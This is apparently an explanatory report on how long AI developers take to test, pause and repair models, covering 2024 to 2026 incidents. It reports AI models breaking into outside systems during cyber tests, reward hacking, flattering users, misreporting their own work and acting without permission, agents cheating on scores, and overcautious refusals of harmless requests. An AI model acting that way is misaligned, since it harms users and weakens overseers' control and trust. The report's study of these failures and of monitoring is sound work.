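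### What longer testing might catch

Some faults are rare, and finding them takes many attempts. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of showing up in 1,000 tests and a 95% chance in 3,000. A developer can run these tests in an afternoon if they are short. But if each test is a ten-hour agent task, 3,000 tests take 30,000 hours of running time, which is 12.5 days with 100 tasks running at once or 30 hours with 1,000.

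More computing power can therefore shorten an existing test, but it helps less with designing a new one. People also need longer to find faults when models become more robust, as Meta's red-teamers did with Llama 2.

Long tasks can also expose faults that short tests don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some employees use a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the length and variety of tasks in real use.

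On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a cybersecurity exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

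These cases only partly support longer testing. The employees who used OpenAI's model found faults because they gave it new kinds of work, and another month of the old tests might have found nothing. Anthropic's audit also lacked a test for the behaviour that mattered. Extra time would have helped if evaluators had used it to try unfamiliar tasks. Even a small update can pass the existing tests and still have faults, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.

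### Testing throughout training

The argument for short final windows depends on developers finding most faults earlier. For example, during reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic found that the model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" in its answers, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the training tasks, losing three days of training. If it had found the faults only after the run finished, it might have had to repeat much more of it.

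Anthropic had developed its monitoring after Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to exploit flaws in its rewards went undetected until late in training. By 2026 an automated system reviewed every reinforcement learning environment (a task with its tools and scoring) before and during training. But the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each one the system flagged, and problems accumulated faster than people could fix them.

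In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software and the review process, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before another training run could use it. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Even after this, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

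Automation had therefore moved the wait to an earlier stage. Programs could flag thousands of environments quickly, but people still had to judge the flags.

Outside evaluators can start earlier too. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four organisations access to internal material such as checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models while they train. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training, and Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers.

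An evaluator who has followed a run for weeks will need less time with the final checkpoint than one who sees the model for the first time. OpenAI's 2025 defence of shorter testing is therefore more plausible for the evaluators who have this access, though they did not have it when they tested o3. They still need to return after a fault is fixed to check the repair. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they reported their findings in October.

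### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

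On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It used the time to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers used smaller runs to collect more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

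OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, which was not involved in that incident, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further protections. It also reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

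The large run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI doesn't say when it had planned to start the run, so the full delay is unknown, but it was at least ten days, counting from the announcement. The run was for future versions of Astra, which explains how OpenAI could release the first version only six days after the restart.

"Two weeks" also understates how long some work stopped. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company moved safety and alignment work first. Experiments usually take up more of a project than its final runs, so delaying small runs can affect the next model as much as delaying a large one.

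OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the generation it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, 160 GPUs generated answers, so similar monitoring would need about 32 more. If Ai2 had to run the monitoring on the same 160 GPUs, generation would slow down, and a five-day run limited by generation speed would take about six days.

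Monitoring can also interrupt a run. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Anthropic's pauses

After its July incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape or probe the training environment. It had to design the classifier so that training wouldn't teach the model to avoid detection.

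By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others still needed an updated version of the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its training these environments made up or whether the pause delayed a release.

The company also paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, including those run by outside partners. It restarted them once it had improved its safeguards and the partners had new testing rules. Such pauses can delay a release, because a developer may need the results of the suspended tests before it can approve the model.

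Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that cites TechCrunch, reports that the company said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. Such a delay postpones when post-training of the next model can begin, but doesn't lengthen post-training itself.

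### OpenAI's eleven days in September

OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also paused evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents test the security of its research systems, then repaired the weaknesses they found and tightened its network restrictions.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By November, it held that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

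| Company | Work that stopped | Length | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to production training environments | About a month from April | New software, new review process and repaired environments |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
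| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | New classifier, with manual review for some |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests, repairs and tighter network restrictions |

Each pause of known length lasted longer than the nine days Olmo 3's entire post-training took. Such a pause also delays fixes for existing faults if those fixes need the same models and clusters. A developer could still change a filter or the system prompt in the meantime, but a fix that needed reinforcement learning would have to wait.

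On 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", in an essay that The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises. The company said it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. It hasn't published an estimate of that cost.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra had come out. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead with a task without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

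OpenAI had recently reported progress on the second of these behaviours. On 1 September, it called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date" and said it was far more likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to stay within its authorised scope. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A successor can therefore lose an improvement that its predecessor showed only weeks earlier, so each release needs its own testing even when the previous one did well.

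The cancellation was separate from OpenAI's September pause in training, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company cancelled the model in the normal course of business because it would not have been good for users.

OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models. It would then not have to repeat pretraining, but it would still have to repeat at least the later part of post-training and all of the final evaluation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a later post about protecting models from copying, mentions GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It doesn't say whether they use the same base model or how OpenAI corrected the two faults.

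The case is some evidence that evaluation before release can still change a decision when models follow one another quickly. But OpenAI found the fault at the end, after it had paid for the training, and had to give up the planned release.

### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed moving part of the safety review to before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with a full safety case as the long-term aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

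Unlike that definition, OpenAI's proposal would require the argument before a training run continues, not only before deployment. The company acknowledges that such a case can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability may bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

An article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure in more detail:

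1. The training team documents how it will train for good behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.

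If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A new discovery that undermines the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all training that depends on that safety case. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

The four steps must happen in order, so they could delay a run by days or weeks. A team could do much of the work while engineers prepare data and test the recipe on smaller models, and it could reuse parts of an earlier case for a similar run. The delay would be greatest for a new kind of training, where the team has little previous evidence to cite. For a short run to correct one fault, a full new case could take longer than the training, unless the reviewers accepted an amendment to the old one.

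In November, OpenAI confirmed that its safety cases and other new requirements were slowing its model releases. In an essay of 30 November, it proposed requiring all frontier developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Post-training produces many of those gains, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could let a model become much more capable without triggering a new review. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity.

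## How long known behaviour faults took to correct, 2024 to 2026

Tests before release miss some faults, which the developer then has to correct in a model that people are already using. In April 2025, OpenAI removed a flattering version of ChatGPT about five days after its release began. In 2024, Google took six months to let its Gemini assistant draw people again. The two companies used different remedies, which required different amounts of work.

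### Four remedies and what they wait for

| Remedy | What the developer needs first | What must happen before users benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | An earlier version without the fault | Replacing the model on every server |
| Changed system prompt or filter | A rough idea of what triggers the fault | A short test and a software update |
| Targeted retraining | New examples, comparisons or rewards, and a test for the fault | Training, a full evaluation and a release |
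| New cycle | A new pretrained model or a rebuilt recipe | Every stage of post-training and evaluation |

A rollback doesn't require a diagnosis. The developer only has to know that the earlier version behaved better.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. For the missing contract, these might include asking for the file whenever a user mentions one without attaching it. An engineer could write and release this instruction in a day, but the model may not always follow it. A filter could check any mention of an attachment against the list of uploaded files.

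Targeted retraining changes the model's weights, usually by repeating a late stage of post-training or continuing to train the released model. The developer then has to test the whole model again. A new training cycle takes the longest, but it may be the only fix if the fault comes from pretraining.

A developer can also switch off the affected feature. This protects users at once but leaves them without the feature until another remedy is ready.

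### Five days with a flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, almost a year after OpenAI first offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it released an update that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted a few days could affect many of them.

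| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback for free users overnight, with paying users to follow that day |
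| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

The dates for free and paying users come from Sam Altman's statement on 29 April, which The Decoder (2025) reports. The replacement model was already finished, but OpenAI says the rollback still took around 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

OpenAI had withdrawn the update about five days after the release began, and about two days after the Sunday when it was sure there was a problem. The correction time is somewhere around these figures, but it can't be given exactly because OpenAI doesn't date the first complaint. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Counting from then, the correction took longer by an unknown number of days.

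OpenAI also completed the rollback before it had finished diagnosing the fault. On 2 May, three days after restoring the old model, it still described its explanation as an early assessment.

### How several good changes made a bad one

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

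Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This can happen if, to use invented numbers, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals based on users' reactions both score the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

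| Weight of the signals | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 85%, one new signal 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Main signal 70%, both new signals 15% each | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Training rewards flattery only when both new signals are used. With either one alone, the honest answer still scores higher, so an engineer who tests the two changes separately will approve both. OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments independently, combines them into one model and evaluates the result, so it has to catch any such interaction in that last evaluation.

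### What the tests covered

The combined model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, and in an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who received it with those of other users. Thumbs-up ratings were used in training and were also among the measures in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to score well on both. A longer A/B test would have made the favourable result more certain without removing this weakness.

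None of the tests that OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

Some testers disliked the model's behaviour, mainly its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

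OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases it would first offer a model to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

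A volunteer phase delays release, but it could help a developer notice a fault sooner. It also limits how many people the fault reaches. If a few thousand volunteers had complained first, ChatGPT's other users would never have received the April update.

### The longer wait for a retrained GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was testing new fixes, including changes to its core training techniques and a greater emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction. Neither of its two accounts gives a date for a retrained GPT-4o without the fault.

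OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved new post-training, so this pace gives a rough idea of how long a repair might take. An urgent repair could be faster because it can have a narrower aim and take priority over other work, but OpenAI also had to revise how it collected and used feedback, and to build the missing tests. Ten weeks would be 35 times as long as the two days between OpenAI's conclusion on Sunday and the end of the rollback.

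### Grok and the instructions xAI blamed

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that supplied Grok with instructions and accidentally restored a set of old ones. Staff noticed the problem in Grok's replies the next morning and began to investigate. The company disabled the chatbot after the change had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed.

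To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which parts matter. It traced the behaviour to three instructions for Grok to speak plainly without fear of causing offence, match the tone of the post it was answering, and keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok repeated extremist views from the conversations it joined. xAI had removed the old code and reorganised the surrounding system by late on 11 July, when it published this explanation.

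If the explanation is right, xAI didn't need to retrain the model and corrected the fault less than four days after staff noticed it. The experiments could also be quick, because an engineer can delete a line of instructions and ask the same questions again within minutes. OpenAI would have had to repeat a training run to test the influence of one reward signal in the same way.

Instructions may not have been the full cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change over the 4 July weekend, when xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a part as well.

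Musk wrote in a post on 12 July, reproduced by the technology site Maginative, that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the company's next foundation model to be much better.

Both accounts could be true. The instructions may have triggered behaviour that the model had picked up in training, so removing them would stop the worst replies but leave the tendency in place. In that case, the quick correction was temporary, and correcting the tendency itself had to wait for a new cycle.

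The incident also affected Grok 4, a newer version. Willison (2025) quotes an xAI notice about two faults the company had found by 15 July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral joke in which it called itself MechaHitler. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the system prompt to reduce both faults. The first was a fault that xAI had already corrected, but it came back through web pages about it. Neither a rollback nor retraining would have removed those pages.

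### Six months without people in Gemini's images

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities and refused some ordinary requests. Google stopped it from drawing people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, for example when a user asked for football players, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

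Google therefore had an explanation within a day of the pause but took far longer to release a fix. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement of the feature's return to 28 August, 188 days after the pause. The feature had been available for about three weeks before the pause.

Even then, the feature would return gradually, going first to paying subscribers who used English over the following days, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. The images now came from Imagen 3, which replaced Imagen 2. Google had also improved its evaluation sets, done more red-teaming and written clearer principles for the product. It still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors.

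The repair itself may have needed less than six months. Google may have decided to wait for Imagen 3, which it was developing anyway, rather than retune a model it was about to replace. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai also announced structural changes, new product guidelines and an improved launch process. Google doesn't say how long any of these took.

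Switching off the feature also made the delay easier to accept, because most of Gemini's other functions didn't depend on pictures of people. OpenAI could not have left ChatGPT without a model for six months.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress gives the clearest dates for targeted retraining. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, to respond better to people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, who might harm themselves, or who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

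OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process, with three steps before any training. The company defined the possible harms, began to measure them, and checked its definitions with outside experts. It then retrained the model and adjusted the product, and measured the harms again.

Much of this work needed specialists, and more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part over several months. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the models' responses, and advised on the general approach. In one exercise, clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from new and old models. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as the contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT in 2022. Expertise evidently did not remove the disagreements that make such data slow to collect.

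The fault was hard to measure because it was rare. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector were right 99% of the time, both for these messages and for all others, then in a million messages it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Only about one flagged message in 100 would be relevant. OpenAI therefore also tested models on conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them.

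OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new model with the 15 August version. The table shows the share of responses that met OpenAI's policies, except in the last two rows, which come from a test of short factual questions.

| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
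| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Correct factual answers | 46% | 44% |
| Invented factual answers (lower is better) | 49% | 52% |

The largest gains are on new tests that OpenAI built around cases where its existing models did badly, so the August scores look worse than the model's everyday performance. OpenAI estimates smaller gains in real conversations, with responses that fell short of its standards becoming 65% less common in those about severe mental health symptoms and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. In the clinicians' ratings, undesired responses fell by 39% to 52%, but relative to GPT-4o instead of the August model.

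Most other safety scores rose too, including those for resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so the small losses on extremism and factual questions may be partly due to chance.

How long the correction took depends on when the clock starts:

- The new model arrived 49 days after the August version with which OpenAI compared it.
- It arrived 31 days after 2 September, when OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a 120-day plan for this work.
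- It arrived 154 days after 2 May, when OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns.

The longest of these is probably closest to the correction time as users would experience it, because the company already knew of the risk by 2 May. It may still be too short, since OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance before then. The 31-day figure leaves out part of the work, because the September plan described that work as already in progress.

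OpenAI also used quicker measures. It moved some sensitive conversations to other models that it considered safer, gave users easier access to crisis hotlines and reminded them to take breaks during long sessions. In a post after the October update, OpenAI described further efforts to recognise risks that become clear only over time.

### The cases compared

In the table, a lasting remedy is a new version of the model or its instructions that removes or greatly reduces the fault. A rollback counts as a first mitigation, because it also removes the update's improvements. Cells are empty where the companies' accounts don't include a date.

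| Case | Detection | First mitigation | Lasting remedy | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | By 22 February 2024 | 22 February 2024, feature switched off | From 28 August 2024 | New image model |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 27 April 2025 | 27 April, system prompt; 28–29 April, rollback | | System prompt and rollback |
| Grok's extremist replies | 8 July 2025 | 8 July, chatbot disabled | By 11 July 2025, though Musk's comments cast doubt on it | Changed instructions |
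| Grok 4's surname and opinions | | By 15 July 2025, system prompt | | System prompt |
| ChatGPT and users in distress | | | 3 October 2025 | Targeted retraining |

The first mitigation came on the day of detection in the GPT-4o and Grok cases, and probably within days for Gemini. The lasting fixes took from a few days to six months, and the only quick one did not involve training.

These cases are a selected sample, because companies tend to publish a detailed account after a public scandal, and a scandal requires a fault that many users can easily recognise. Praise for Hitler and flattery of the user are much easier to notice than a wrong clause in the summary of a long contract. Less obvious faults may last for months before anyone reports them, and a company can correct them in a routine update without saying so. The table also omits faults found before release, such as those that led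 OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The companies also chose which dates to give. An account that starts when staff became certain of a fault leaves out the time they only suspected it. The short detection times in the table are therefore probably better than typical, and nobody can calculate an industry average from them.

### Automated researchers and ten known faults

By 2026, researchers were trying to automate the search for targeted repairs. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an AI agent that fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias. A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave copies of Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models:

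- sycophancy
- obeying jailbreaks
- following instructions hidden in documents or tool results
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on one fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it. A monitoring model checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to train on the test questions.

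Three to five public tests measured each fault. For each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of two tests has a mean of 50%, while one that closes 90% on one test and 10% on the other has a mean of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%.

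Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results for all ten faults on a test that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Sycophancy was among the hardest faults to correct, and the best method in the main run on it closed 26.4% of the gap.

For sycophancy, the training method mattered more than the data. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning but let them write any examples they liked, the best result was 4.5%. It rose to 18.7% when the agents could also use a KL penalty to keep the model close to chosen reference answers. The researchers ran each version only once, but the difference suggests that writing better examples quickly might do little to fix a fault like GPT-4o's.

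### The comparison with 28 people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas for correcting seven of the faults. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 in total. Chen's team then carried out the training for them.

On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. Their advantage over the best human proposal was much smaller, at 20% according to Anthropic.

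The contest was also uneven because people submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

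Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960. That is less than the $1,200 one person would earn for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Training 150 methods for 30 minutes each takes another 75 GPU-hours, not counting scoring.

### Refusals and other side effects

The study rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. The main experiments didn't test other abilities, so an accepted method could have damaged them.

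Training against a single test was especially risky because a model could adapt to that test without losing the fault. In one experiment, a method for resisting hidden instructions closed 70.9% of the gap on the test that the agents were trying to improve, but only 2.0% on a second test, and it worsened the result on a third.

In two longer experiments, 12 agents spent a week correcting ten faults together in a larger model. Each agent had eight GPUs, so each experiment had about 16,000 GPU-hours available. A method failed if it made the model refuse more harmless requests.

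| | 32-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Versions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected for refusing too much, alone or with other reasons | 69 | 84 |
| Best accepted score | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best rejected score | 48.0 | 54.4 |

The agents reached much higher safety scores only by making the model less helpful. Meta had earlier run into the same problem with Llama 2-Chat. A developer under pressure to correct a fault within days might accept such a model unless a test for unnecessary refusals was already in place.

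The monitors also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts.

### Why a repair in a study is not a released one

One experiment used a model closer to a commercial one. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model than Opus 4.8, tried to correct all ten faults in an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

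Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure. That figure warrants caution because production training has to shape far more behaviour than the ten faults in the test, and the checkpoint had already received some alignment training.

The 60 hours cover the data and training steps of a correction, along with a narrow evaluation. The faults were already known, and the agents started with a way to measure them. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update. Agents like these would have had no score to improve until somebody had noticed the flattery, defined it and built a reliable measure. The same kind of preparation took up much of the work on users in distress.

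A released model would need further checks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Tülu 3's safety scores fell during later training of that kind. Outside evaluators would also have to examine the model, and senior staff would have to approve it.

The fast search also depends on short experiments. Five agents can try 150 methods in about 15 hours when each training run lasts 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each trial took two days, the same 150 trials would take the five agents two months.
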